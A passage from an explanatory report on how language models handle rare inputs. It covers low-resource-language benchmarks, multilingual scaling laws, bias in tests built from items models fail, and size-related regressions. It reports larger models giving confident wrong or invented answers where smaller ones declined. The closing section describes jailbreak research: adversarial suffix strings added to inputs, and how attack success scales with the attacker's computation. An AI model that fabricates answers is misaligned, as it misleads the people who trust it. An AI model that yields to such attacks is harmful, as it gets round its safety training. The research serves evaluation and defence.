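When Xion and colleagues rewrote these questions to make clear which subject they meant, accuracy rose by up to 24.7%. Some of the errors that earlier studies attributed to missing knowledge therefore came from ambiguous questions. The gain was much larger for systems that look up documents than for models working from memory, presumably because an ambiguous name also leads a search to the wrong page.

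Retrieving more documents did not improve the answers, but the systems did very well when given only the right ones, so the remaining difficulty was mostly picking out the right document. Better search won't always solve this, because ordinary users also ask ambiguous questions, and a model may have to ask which subject they mean.

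## Low-resource languages and the gap to English

Most of the tests so far asked about rare facts in English. A question about a common fact can also be rare if someone asks it in a low-resource language, meaning one with little text online. Yoruba is low-resource even though tens of millions of people speak it, mainly in Nigeria.

Anthropic gives its Claude models the same multiple-choice exam questions in 15 languages and reports each result as a percentage of the model's own score in English. A score of 90% in Yoruba means the model gets nine questions right in Yoruba for every ten it gets right in English. The first three rows below come from a table Anthropic published in 2025, and the other four come from its *Multilingual support*, as of November 2026.

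| Model | Table | Spanish | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 2025 | 94.6% | 64.7% | 46.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 v2 | 2025 | 96.9% | 83.9% | 64.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2025 | 98.0% | 89.5% | 78.9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2026 | 98.1% | 94.0% | 87.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2026 | 99.0% | 96.9% | 93.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2026 | 99.3% | 98.3% | 96.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2026 | 99.8% | 99.2% | 98.5% |

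The lowest of these figures, Haiku 3.5's 46.1% in Yoruba, is worse than it looks because the questions have four options. A model that scores 80% in English would reach 31% of that score in Yoruba by guessing. If Haiku 3.5 scored 80% in English, its Yoruba result was only about a fifth of the way from guessing to its English level.

### Model tier and generation

Anthropic sells its models in tiers, from the cheapest, Haiku, through Sonnet and Opus to Fable. It doesn't publish their parameter counts, so the tier is only a rough guide to size.

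Comparing models within a generation shows the effect of tier. Among the 5.5 models, the gap between Yoruba and English shrinks from 13 points for Haiku to 6.4 for Sonnet and 3.7 for Opus. In the 3.5 generation, Sonnet was 18.8 points ahead of Haiku, but Opus 4 was only 2.5 points ahead of Sonnet 4.

Within the same tier, Yoruba results improved between generations, from 46.1% to 87.0% for Haiku and from 78.9% to 96.3% for Opus. The cheapest model of 2026 does better in Yoruba than the most expensive one in the 2025 table, so newer generations have helped more than higher tiers. The tables don't show how much of the improvement came from larger models. But Sonnet 4 was slightly behind the older Sonnet 3.7 in Yoruba and about two points behind in Swahili.

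The two tables also use different tests. The 2025 table uses professional translations of MMLU, an English test, while the 2026 table uses Global-MMLU, which extends MMLU to 42 languages. Anthropic ran the 2026 models at their highest reasoning effort and left out questions that a safety filter blocked or that the model did not answer, up to 1.7% of the total. These changes may explain some of the rise between the tables. Fable 5.2's remaining gap is only 1.5 points, but it could be about twice as large if the model would have got the excluded Yoruba questions wrong.

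Yoruba has the lowest score of the 15 languages for every model in both tables. Its gap to English was about ten times that of Spanish with Opus 4, and about five times with Opus 5.5. Errors on this fixed list of languages have fallen a lot, but the order of the languages has hardly changed.

### Knowing facts and knowing a language

An exam question in Yoruba tests whether a model can read Yoruba and whether it knows the answer. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026) argue that tests of this kind mostly measure knowledge. They compared the scores of three open models, each with and without step-by-step reasoning, on INCLUDE, a multiple-choice test with questions written in many languages. The scores closely followed the models' scores on an English knowledge test (rank correlation 0.83) but did not follow users'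 ratings on LMArena, a site where people compare models' answers (−0.26).

Skorobogat and colleagues also sorted one model's mistakes by hand. In Bengali and Chinese, more than 96% of its mistakes on INCLUDE came from wrong or missing facts, and hardly any from misreading the question. The models did almost all their reasoning in English, whatever the language of the question.

Six sets of scores are too few to support much of a conclusion about the ratings. The objection is also weaker against Anthropic's figures, because dividing by the English score removes much of the gain from knowing more facts and leaves mostly the loss from reading the question in Yoruba. But a model may read Yoruba well enough to pick the right option and still write the language badly.

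### Translating into a language and back

Round-trip translation tests both reading and writing. A model translates an English sentence into, say, Fijian, then translates its own Fijian back into English without seeing the original. If the meaning has changed, at least one of the translations was wrong. A judge only has to compare two English sentences, so it doesn't need to know Fijian better than the model does.

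Round-trip translation has known weaknesses as a test. Errors in the two steps can cancel out, and a good first translation can be mistranslated back into the original language. A bad score doesn't show which step failed.

The largest set of results for individual languages comes from *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a benchmark that the translation company RWS published in August 2026. It covers 53 models, released between May 2024 and June 2026, and 30 languages, of which ten are high-resource, ten medium-resource and ten low-resource. Burkert and colleagues measure a language's rarity by its share of the pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. English has 41%, while Fijian and Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan, have 0.0001% each, or one page in a million.

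The test uses the same 100 English sentences for all 29 other languages. They were written to have meanings that translation tends to lose, and some contain idioms. If "raining cats and dogs" is translated back into English as heavy rain, that counts as a success because the meaning survived. Models had the most trouble with sentences about two people of the same gender, where the translation back often no longer shows who did what.

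Three small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google grade each result from 1 to 5, and Burkert and colleagues convert the average to a scale from 0 to 1. A grade of 3, or 0.5 on that scale, means the core of the meaning survived but something substantial was lost. On a sample of 300 results, the models' average grade correlated at 0.78 with the average grade from three professional linguists, who agreed with one another slightly less (0.71). The main results use the 50 sentences that four strong models found hardest. M-GATE's other task, spotting grammatical errors, uses different sentences for each language, so it can't be used to compare languages.

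Across all models, German averaged 0.88 and French 0.87, while Fijian averaged 0.29, Quechua 0.30 and Guarani 0.31. Scores for the 29 languages had a correlation of 0.86 with the logarithm of each language's share of the web. The correlation was about as strong among Indo-European languages and among the rest, so it isn't only due to high scores for European languages.

### Rare languages and larger models

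The averages near 0.3 include many small and older models. The best score for any model was 0.68 in Fijian, 0.64 in Quechua and 0.74 in Guarani. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 comes in three sizes, which shows how much of the difference goes with size. Nano is the smallest and Mini is in the middle. All three were reasoning at high effort:

| Language | Share of web pages | GPT-5.4 Nano | GPT-5.4 Mini | GPT-5.4 |
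|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 5.98% | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Tagalog | 0.010% | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Maltese | 0.003% | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Kinyarwanda | 0.003% | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Quechua | 0.001% | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Guarani | 0.001% | 0.22 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Fijian | 0.0001% | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Dzongkha | 0.0001% | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.72 |

The full model scored no higher than Mini in German, but 0.18 higher in Guarani. In the full results, Nano scored below 0.5 in seven of the eight languages with 0.004% of web pages or less, and above 0.5 in the other 21. Mini scored below 0.5 only in Quechua, and the full model never did. If we treat 0.5 as half success, Nano's tail boundary lies between 0.004% and 0.009% of web pages, and the full model's lies below the share of the rarest language tested.

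Models recover some of the missing ability when they have more time to reason. The full GPT-5.4 scored 0.42 in Fijian without reasoning and 0.68 at high reasoning effort. In Guarani its score rose from 0.37 to 0.71, and in German it stayed at 0.91. Reasoning improved translation in all 27 of Burkert and colleagues' comparisons, by 0.05 on average. As with the stored facts that Calderon and colleagues studied, a model may know more of a rare language than it shows in a quick answer.

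Larger models do not always do better in low-resource languages, though. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, which has 550 billion parameters in total, scored 0.90 in German and 0.27 in Khmer, the language of Cambodia. The 31-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 scored 0.93 in German and 0.72 in Khmer. Mistral Medium 3.5 scored 0.03 in Khmer without reasoning, although it scored 0.68 in Thai.

These developers also differ in how they split Khmer into tokens before training. A set of tokens designed mainly for English breaks other scripts into many small pieces. Mistral's and Nvidia's models need 10 to 13 times as many tokens per character for Khmer and Tigrinya as for English, while Google's need at most 3.4 times as many. Burkert and colleagues say that some companies leave a language out of their training text while others invest in it, which would explain both the token counts and the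 scores.

### The ceiling effect

Burkert and colleagues also fitted trends to the scores by model release date. Over about two years, the average for low-resource languages rose from 0.33 to 0.51, while the average for high-resource languages rose only from 0.82 to 0.85, so the gap shrank from 0.49 to 0.34. The best models now average about 0.74 on low-resource languages.

Part of the narrowing comes from a ceiling effect. High-resource languages were already close to the maximum score, so almost any progress would have narrowed the gap. One way to allow for this is to compare how much each group's shortfall from a perfect score of 1 shrank. It fell by 17% for high-resource languages and by 27% for low-resource ones.

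But a perfect score may be impossible on sentences this hard. The best models average about 0.90 on high-resource languages. If that is close to the practical maximum, the shortfalls from it shrank by about 38% and 32%, and low-resource languages were not catching up any faster by this measure. Their translations still improved a great deal, whatever the maximum is.

The trend compares models by release date, so it doesn't isolate the effect of size. The mix of developers also changed over time, and few of the models came out before 2025.

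### Maltese

Maltese and Kinyarwanda make up the same share of web pages, but GPT-5.4 scored 0.91 in Maltese, as high as in German, and 0.68 in Kinyarwanda. The average score in Maltese across all models was about 0.74, far higher than we would expect from its share of the web.

Burkert and colleagues suggest that this is because Maltese is an official language of the European Union. EU institutions translate large numbers of documents into Maltese, and a model learns much more from matched translations than from the same amount of ordinary text. A language with few speakers (Maltese has about half a million) can therefore stop being a rare input without models getting larger, if someone pays for the translations.

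The example also shows that web share is a rough measure of rarity. It ignores page quality, and it probably misses some pages in scripts such as Khmer or Ge'ez (used for Tigrinya) because language-identification software recognizes them less reliably.

### Four languages in a row

Skorobogat and colleagues built a harder round-trip test, Lost in Translation. Each of its 200 English texts goes through four languages and back to English, along eight routes. The South American route, for example, goes through Portuguese, Quechua, Spanish and then Guarani. A judge model deducts 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one, and a text passes if it scores at least 80.

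Alibaba's Qwen models make it possible to compare two sizes within each of two generations. None of the models in this table were reasoning step by step:

| Model | High-resource routes | Medium-resource routes | Low-resource routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 30 billion parameters | 42.3% | 11.5% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3, 235 billion | 67.7% | 46.5% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3.5, 35 billion | 63.8% | 32.5% | 1.2% |
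| Qwen3.5, 397 billion | 87.3% | 76.5% | 18.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, size undisclosed | 97.0% | 94.7% | 59.2% |

In the older generation, the larger model gained 35 points on medium-resource routes and almost nothing on low-resource ones. In the newer generation, the larger model gained 44 points on medium-resource routes and 17 on low-resource ones. This roughly fits the moving-boundary reading, since the low-resource routes improved only once performance on the medium-resource ones was fairly good.

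Chaining five translations makes the change look more sudden than it is, because a text passes only if its meaning survives all five. If each translation independently had a 90% chance of keeping the meaning, 59% of texts would pass, about the same as Gemini 3 Flash on the low-resource routes. At 30% per translation, only 0.2% would pass. The larger Qwen3 model could therefore have improved considerably on single translations without its score rising much. On M-GATE, a Qwen3 model of the same size scored 0.00 in Quechua and 0.06 in Guarani, which suggests that the larger model was still weak in the South American languages. Skorobogat and colleagues point out that this model doesn't officially support some of the languages on these routes.

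Reasoning also looks less helpful on this test than on M-GATE. It raised the pass rate on low-resource routes from 18.2% to 28.0% for the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, but lowered it from 32.0% to 27.2% for the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4. Reasoning often made translations of informal text worse.

### A scaling law for many languages

The scaling law given earlier treats all training text alike. When a model learns many languages, that leaves out two things. Developers run out of text in some languages, and text in one language can help or hinder a model in learning another. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, ran 774 training experiments with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters and fitted a law that includes both. It keeps the original form:

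L = E + A/N^α + B/D_eff^β

L is now the loss in one language, which we can call the target, and E is the irreducible loss, written L₀ earlier. The new part is D_eff, the effective amount of training text:

D_eff = S(D_t) + Σ τ_i S(D_i) + τ_other S(D_other)

- D_t is the number of tokens in the target language, such as Swahili.
- D_i is the number of tokens in another language i, and τ_i is what one of those tokens is worth compared with a Swahili token. The sum usually covers the three languages that appear most often alongside the target.
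- D_other is the number of tokens in all remaining languages, which share a single weight, τ_other.

The function S discounts repeated text. If U is the amount of different text available in a language, then:

S(D) = D, if D is at most U

S(D) = U × [1 + (1 − e^(−λ(D/U − 1)))/λ], if D is larger than U

The first pass through the text counts in full, and each later pass counts for less than the one before, at a rate set by λ. If λ were 0.5, ten passes would be worth about as much as one pass through three times as much fresh text, and further passes would add almost nothing.

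For a low-resource language such as Swahili, the first part of D_eff stops growing once a model has read all the available text a few times. The loss can then fall only if the model gets more parameters or more useful text in other languages. Longpre and colleagues found that returns to more computation diminished for Hindi and Swahili as the models reused the same text.

### How languages help or hinder each other

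To find out which languages help a model learn which others, Longpre and colleagues trained 2-billion-parameter models on equal amounts of two languages. They counted how many tokens each model needed to match the loss of a model trained on 42 billion tokens of the target language alone.

If the second language makes no difference, the mixed model needs 84 billion tokens, since only half of its text is in the target language, and the transfer score is 0. The score is 0.5 if the model needs only 63 billion tokens, which means the second language helped, and −0.5 if it needs 105 billion, which means the second language hurt. Longpre and colleagues measured 80 of 1,444 language pairs directly and estimated the rest from other results.

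English was among the five most helpful languages for 19 of the 30 target languages in the main table, followed by French with 16 and Spanish with 13. Pairs of languages with the same script interfered with each other less (an average score of −0.23) than pairs with different scripts (−0.39). Related languages such as Spanish and Portuguese helped each other, but across all pairs, how much one language helped another barely predicted how much it was helped in return. Urdu and Pashto, which both have little text online, had clearly negative scores with all the other languages.

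A rare language therefore gets less help if it has its own script and no well-documented relatives. Two languages with equally little text can have quite different amounts of effective text.

### The curse of multilinguality

The average scores are negative partly because the two languages have to share one model's capacity. Researchers call the general problem the curse of multilinguality: when developers add languages to a model of fixed size, it can get worse at each of them. Longpre and colleagues separated the effects of capacity and text with a second formula, in which K is the number of languages:

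L = L∞ + A × K^φ/N^α + B × K^ψ/D_t^β

L∞ has the same role as E. The exponent φ was 0.11, so doubling the number of languages raises the parameter term by about 8%. The exponent ψ was −0.04, so the same doubling lowers the data term by about 3%, because training on one language slightly improves performance on others. The curse of multilinguality therefore exists but is mild, and it is weaker in larger models.

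Longpre and colleagues used this formula to work out how much a model has to grow to take on more languages without getting worse at the ones it has. Covering four times as many languages requires 1.4 times the parameters and 2.74 times the total text. For example, a model with 10 billion parameters that learns 25 languages from a trillion tokens would need 14 billion parameters and 2.74 trillion tokens to cover 100 languages equally well. Each language would have about 27 billion tokens instead of 40 billion, a drop of 32%, and training would take about 3.8 times the computation.

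On these figures, model capacity is not much of an obstacle to adding languages, since the number of parameters has to grow far less than the number of languages. A shortage of text is a bigger problem. The calculation assumes that every language gets an equal share of the training text and ignores repetition, but Fijian makes up only one web page in a million and has far fewer than 27 billion tokens. The formula also predicts loss, which may not fall at the same rate as translation errors, and even the largest models used to derive it are tiny compared with current ones.

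In this work, further training a multilingual model on a single language gave better results for that language than training from scratch, until the training budget reached somewhere between 144 and 283 billion tokens. Few low-resource languages have that much text, so they will usually do best as part of a large multilingual model.

Larger models do not always narrow the gap. *Language-Conditioned Visual Grounding with CLIP Multilingual* (de Curtò, Liz and de Zarzà, 2026) compares two models that locate objects in images from a word. The difference between high- and low-resource languages was 0.114 in the smaller model and 0.143 in the larger. The larger model did worse on Basque and Luxembourgish but better on Arabic.

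### The languages that tests leave out

Language models now do poorly on fewer of the languages in fixed test lists. The gap between Yoruba and English on exam questions has nearly closed, and the best models can translate a difficult sentence into Fijian and back while keeping most of its meaning. Performance improved roughly in order from the more common languages to the rarer ones, as we would expect if failures were moving to rarer languages and had already moved past most of those on the lists.

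Anthropic's tables cover only 15 languages, M-GATE 30 and Global-MMLU 42, while people speak roughly 7,000. If M-GATE's relationship between web share and quality continues beyond Fijian, current models should do much worse in most of the other languages. This is an extrapolation, and a single language can depart far from the trend, as Maltese does.

The languages included in tests are also unusual. Burkert and colleagues included only languages with a widely accepted standard form, settled spelling and an institution that sets the rules, because otherwise linguists could not agree on what counts as an error. Kurdish did not qualify because it has two competing standards and two alphabets. Standardized languages are also more likely to have schoolbooks, newspapers and government websites for models to learn from. Test results therefore probably overstate how well models handle languages in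 general, including how reliably their safety training carries over.

Nobody would rely on a model that turns Guarani into nonsense, but one that scores 0.74 is good enough for people to start using it for letters, forms or medical advice. Some of its translations will read well but leave out something important, and a reader who knows only one of the two languages can't easily notice.

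## Tests built from items that models fail

M-GATE's translation task uses the same English sentences for every language, and the best models do fairly well on it even in Fijian. Results are much worse on the benchmark's grammar task, in which models read single sentences in 30 languages and say whether each contains an error. Most models score near chance, mainly because Burkert and colleagues selected sentences that models got wrong.

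Many test makers favor items that models fail, because a test that every model passes can't rank them. But choosing items this way can make failures seem to shrink, or to move to rarer inputs, when neither has happened.

### Sentences that tricked a panel of models

For each language, three professional linguists wrote sentences meant to mislead models. An app ran each sentence through five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick, and the sentence qualified only if at least two of them misjudged it. After the linguists checked one another's work, Burkert and colleagues kept the hardest 50 sentences with an error and the hardest 50 without one.

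One published example is a Finnish sentence that uses "Thaimaaseen" for "to Thailand" instead of the correct "Thaimaahan". Three of the five models accepted it. Burkert and colleagues suggest that models tend to accept mistakes that native speakers often make, because these mistakes are common in training text.

They score the task with the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

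TP is the number of errors the model flags and FN the number it misses. TN is the number of correct sentences it accepts and FP the number it wrongly flags. A perfect model scores 1, random guessing averages 0, and a model that is always wrong scores −1.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the two best models, flagged 78% of the errors but also 42% of the correct sentences. In a set of 100 sentences, half of them with errors, that is 39 errors flagged and 21 correct sentences wrongly flagged, which gives an MCC of about 0.37. Its published score, averaged over languages, is 0.36. Of the 53 models, 29 scored zero or below even at their best settings.

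A model can score below zero if it makes the same mistakes as the models used to select the test items. Suppose a tester keeps only the sentences that one model misjudges. Random guessing would get half of these right, but a second model that makes the same judgment as the first on 70% of them would get only 30% right, for an MCC of about −0.4. The lowest scorer on M-GATE, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, got −0.34. It was not on the panel, so it presumably makes many of the same mistakes as the panel's models.

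Scores fell steeply as the number of panel models that had gotten a sentence wrong increased. The median model's MCC was 0.19 on sentences that two of the five had gotten wrong, 0 on those that three had gotten wrong, and −0.35 on those that four or five had gotten wrong.

Burkert and colleagues also gave five models 541 sentences that had tricked at most one panel model:

| Model | Sentences that tricked at most one panel model | Selected sentences |
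|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.94 | 0.36 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.91 | 0.30 |
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.89 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.68 | −0.16 |

These models can clearly spot many grammatical errors. The first column of scores probably overstates their ability, though, because it leaves out the sentences that two or more models got wrong. Neither column gives the error rate on ordinary writing, since measuring that rate would require a random sample of such writing.

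The selection also distorts comparisons between models. GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick score among the lowest, as you would expect when the sentences were chosen to make them fail. Both are older models, so a plot of scores by release date would exaggerate progress.

Models from the same developer as a panel model can also lose points. When Burkert and colleagues rescored all the models on sentences that would have qualified without a given developer's panel model, Meta's models gained 0.11 relative to the others, and DeepSeek's and xAI's gained 0.07. None of the scored xAI models was on the panel, but an earlier Grok model was. Google's and OpenAI's scores hardly changed, so the selection of sentences doesn't explain the order of the top models.

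### What selection alone produces

Suppose a model answers 10,000 questions and gets 100 wrong. It would get 60 of those wrong every time. The other 40 are slips from a group of 4,000 questions, each of which it gets wrong 1% of the time. A tester then makes a new test from the 100 failures.

On a second try, the model still fails the 60 items but gets nearly all of the other 40 right, so its score rises from 0% to about 40% even though the model itself has not changed.

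Suppose its successor is no better overall. It also always fails 60 questions, but only 30 of them are the same, and it slips just as often on the same 4,000 questions. On the new test it fails about 30 questions and scores 70%.

| Test | Old model | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 questions | 99% | 99% |
| The old model's 100 failures, asked again | 40% | 70% |
| The successor's 100 failures, asked again | 70% | 40% |

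Someone who used only the second test would conclude that failures on hard questions had halved, and someone who used only the third that they had doubled.

Building a new test from each new model's failures can also hide real progress. A third model with a tenth as many failures of each kind would get only ten of the 10,000 questions wrong, so the testers would have to search about 100,000 questions to find 100 failures. Retested on those 100 questions, the model would again score about 40%. Failures would seem to have moved to new questions, although the overall error rate had fallen by 90%. The improvement would show only in the number of questions the testers had to search.

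The same problem affects the hardest of Li's seven tiers, which contains only questions that all six reference models missed. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (2026) notes that several recent benchmarks remove questions that enough models in a panel answer correctly, and calls it circular to score models on questions chosen using their own answers.

*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) reports that removing the items a strong model found easy greatly changed how other models compared on two language tests. A tested model's rank never improved when it had the same base as the model used for filtering.

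### SimpleQA and GPT-4's mistakes

OpenAI built SimpleQA, a widely used test of short factual answers, partly from its own models' mistakes (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*). People wrote questions, looked at four answers to each from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and kept a question only if at least one answer was wrong. The 4,326 questions include "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" (Michio Sugeno).

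This filter is milder than M-GATE's. If each of the four answers had an independent 80% chance of being right, at least one would be wrong 59% of the time, so the filter would keep many fairly easy questions. If each answer had a 99% chance of being right, the filter would keep only about 4% of questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 8.6% | 90.5% | 0.9% |
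| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% |
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 48.1% | 9.2% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1% | 19.6% | 75.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 23.5% | 36.9% | 39.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 36.1% | 35.0% |

Wei and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude models as a check, since nobody had chosen the questions to make them fail. Claude also did badly, which suggests that the questions are hard for models in general. The check is imperfect because Claude often declined to answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right on 44.5% of the questions it answered and GPT-4o on 38.0%, so the selection may have lowered GPT-4o's score by a few points.

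Faults in the test also cause some errors, so a model that knew every fact would still miss some questions. When a third person answered 1,000 of the questions, Wei and colleagues attributed errors on 2.8% of them to real faults in the data, such as a question that did not specify driving or flying distance.

*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) cuts the test to 1,000 questions and corrects errors and redundancy. Its results are reported as F-scores, which combine the share of all questions a model answers correctly with its accuracy on the questions it attempts. The best model tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 55.6, while o1-preview scored 44.8 on the original test. The gain is only approximate because the two question sets differ.

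Comparisons between later models on a fixed set of questions are more reliable. SimpleQA's original questions were not chosen using DeepSeek's models, so that selection is unlikely to explain why the larger DeepSeek V4 model scores higher than the smaller one on SimpleQA Verified.

### Items that only the larger model fails

A larger model can have a better average score and still fail on items that a smaller one gets right. Those failures would be evidence of a new tail of failures, but they are harder to count than one might expect.

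Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, studied BERT, a family of language models that predates ChatGPT. In one task, MNLI, the models judged how the meaning of one sentence relates to that of another. The largest version was wrong and the next largest was right on 4.5% of all items, and the reverse was true on 7%. But two copies of the same size that differed only in the random choices made during the last stage of training disagreed on about 8% of items, despite almost identical overall accuracy. Random variation in training could therefore explain most of the items on which the largest version appeared to do worse.

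To separate the two, Zhong and colleagues trained ten models of each size from scratch and adapted each model to the task five times. They then calculated how often models of each size got each item right. For comparison, they formed two mixed groups, each with half of the small models and half of the large ones. Any difference between the mixed groups had to come from chance.

The largest models did at least 40 percentage points worse than the smallest on 4.2% of the items. The mixed groups differed by that much in the same direction on only 0.35%, so Zhong and colleagues concluded that the largest models were truly worse on at least about 4% of items, even though their overall accuracy was 10 points higher. Across three tasks, this lower bound ranged from 1% to 4%.

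Wrong labels explain some of these cases. In a blind check of MNLI items that the small models almost always got right and the large ones almost always got wrong, 66% had clearly correct labels, compared with 86% of other items. The remaining regressions seem real, but Zhong and colleagues found no pattern in them and did not test whether they involved rare inputs.

Newer models also fail some items that older versions got right. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared successive versions of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When asked for the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen2.5's answer was the blue whale, which the test counts as correct, and Qwen3's was the howler monkey. In each of five updates that raised average accuracy, the old version had solved between 43 and 125 of the problems in one programming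 test, and the new version failed between 10 and 17 of those.

Lucky guesses by the old version do not fully explain these changes. On multiple-choice questions, it had low confidence in most of the lost answers, but on programming problems its confidence was a poor predictor of which answers would be lost. Sheng and Lu ran each version only once per problem and compared releases of similar size, so their counts include noise and do not isolate the effect of scale.

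### Wrong answers in place of no answer

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) reported a different kind of regression in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, published in *Nature*. They tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science and tasks such as reformatting text. They classified each response as right, wrong or avoidant (the model gave no answer).

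Larger models gave more right answers and avoided fewer questions. Among models without instruction training, wrong answers also became more frequent as training computation grew. Instruction training reduced avoidance much further, almost to zero in GPT-4. Models did not reliably avoid hard questions more often than easy ones. People checking the answers often accepted wrong ones.

Avoidant responses from the early models were mostly text that could not be read as an answer, rather than cautious refusals. Replacing them with wrong answers therefore lost few sensible refusals, but the wrong answers could still do more harm, because a reader is more likely to believe a plausible wrong answer than unusable text.

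Results on SimpleQA suggest that whether larger models give more wrong answers depends on the developer. Wrong answers rose from 19.6% of questions with Claude 3 Haiku to 36.9% with the larger Claude 3 Opus, as refusals fell. The share of wrong answers dropped from 90.5% with GPT-4o mini to 60.8% with the larger GPT-4o, because GPT-4o mini hardly ever declined to answer.

Zhou and colleagues left out models that reason step by step or use tools. They later published dozens of examples of similar faults in newer models, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They picked these examples because the models failed, so the examples show that the faults still occurred but not how often.

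Later tests give mixed results. *PhantomBench* (2026) contains questions about concepts that do not exist, so the right response is to point that out. In the Qwen3 family, larger models generally did better up to 14 billion parameters, but the 32-billion-parameter model invented answers far more often. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model also did worse than smaller versions. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that even leading models often answered questions that had no answer or lacked necessary information. Yet Gemini 4 Carbon answered only 5% of AA-Omniscience's questions wrongly, so greater capability does not have to bring frequent wrong answers.

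Larger models may also go wrong later in an answer. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) compared models of different sizes with a stronger one. Scaling narrowed the knowledge gap at the start of an answer up to sevenfold, but the decline within the answer grew up to 39-fold. A test made up only of short factual questions would not detect this decline.

### How to avoid these problems

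Testers should choose the items before any of the models being compared has answered them. Kandpal and colleagues did this with their quiz questions, and Huang and colleagues with their planted tasks, so selecting items that models failed cannot explain the effect of rarity in either study. Such selection can, though, explain part of the pattern in Li's tiers and much of the low performance on M-GATE's grammar task.

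The items should also be sampled by frequency. A tester could divide inputs into bands, such as facts found in about ten, a thousand or 100,000 documents, and draw the same number at random from each. The success rates would show how rare inputs have to be before each model tends to fail. Weighting each band's error rate by how often people ask about such facts would then give the overall error rate.

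Each model needs to answer each item several times. On M-GATE's grammar task, a model's best and worst of three runs in the same language typically differed by 22 percentage points, about twice what you would expect from the number of sentences. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) adapts a method from clinical psychology that divides the change on an item by the standard error of that change and treats the change as real if the result exceeds 1.96.

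Suppose an old model answers a question correctly in nine of ten tries and a new model does so in six of ten. A simple estimate of the standard error of the difference is 0.18, so the drop is about 1.6 standard errors and could be chance. With the same two rates over 40 tries each, the drop would be 3.3 standard errors.

Even with no real change, performance would appear to have got worse by this standard on about 250 of 10,000 questions, so a tester has to subtract the number expected by chance, as Zhong and colleagues did. Repeated answers also measure only the randomness in one trained model's answers. To tell whether a regression comes from size, researchers need more than one separately trained model of each size. Zhong and colleagues could detect some real regressions with only two per size, but training even two copies of a current frontier model would be very expensive.

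## Jailbreak success rates and model size

Unlike ordinary users, attackers look for inputs that make a model fail, and they can keep trying. If each try had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 tries would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

An attack success rate therefore means little unless we know how much effort the attacker spent. It also helps to know how much effort an attacker needs to reach a given success rate. A developer can block every jailbreak on a fixed list while new ones remain as easy to find as before.

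### Size without safety training

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) attacked models from two families. The ten Pythia models range from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and were all trained on the same text, so differences between them come mainly from size. The Qwen2.5 models range from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters.

Howe and colleagues trained most of the models on one of six classification tasks each, such as deciding whether an email is spam, whether a movie review is positive, or which of two words is longer. They ran all six tasks on Pythia and four on Qwen2.5. In a seventh task, they tested whether Qwen2.5's chat models refuse harmful requests.

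The study used classification because even tiny models can do most of these tasks. The smallest Pythia model gets 98% of the spam questions right. The study also counted an attack as successful only if the model had answered correctly before the attack, which excludes the model's ordinary mistakes.

Each attack adds a short string of text to the input. One tries strings at random, and the other two search for strings that push the model toward a wrong answer.

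Larger models were not reliably harder to attack. On movie reviews, the strongest attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Size made no visible difference on the word-length comparison task. In the Qwen2.5 family, larger models did somewhat better on two of the four tasks.

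Only the chat models resisted attacks better with each increase in size. Howe and colleagues think this is because the chat models, unlike the classifiers, had already had safety training.

### More computation for the attacker

The effect of the attacker's effort was much more regular. Attack success rose smoothly with computation for every model and attack. Howe and colleagues describe the trend with this formula:

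log₁₀(ρ/(1 − ρ)) = a log₁₀ κ + b

Here ρ is the attack success rate, κ is the computation spent on the attack, and a and b are constants fitted to each model. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. If a is 0.5 and an attack works 1% of the time, a hundred times as much computation multiplies the odds by ten, which raises the success rate to about 9%. Another hundredfold increase brings it to about 50%, and a third to about 91%.

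A smaller a means that the attacker gains less from extra computation. For the strongest attack, a generally fell as Pythia models grew on four of the six tasks, and hardly changed with size on the other two. A different attack on the spam task showed the opposite trend, with extra computation helping the attacker more against larger models.

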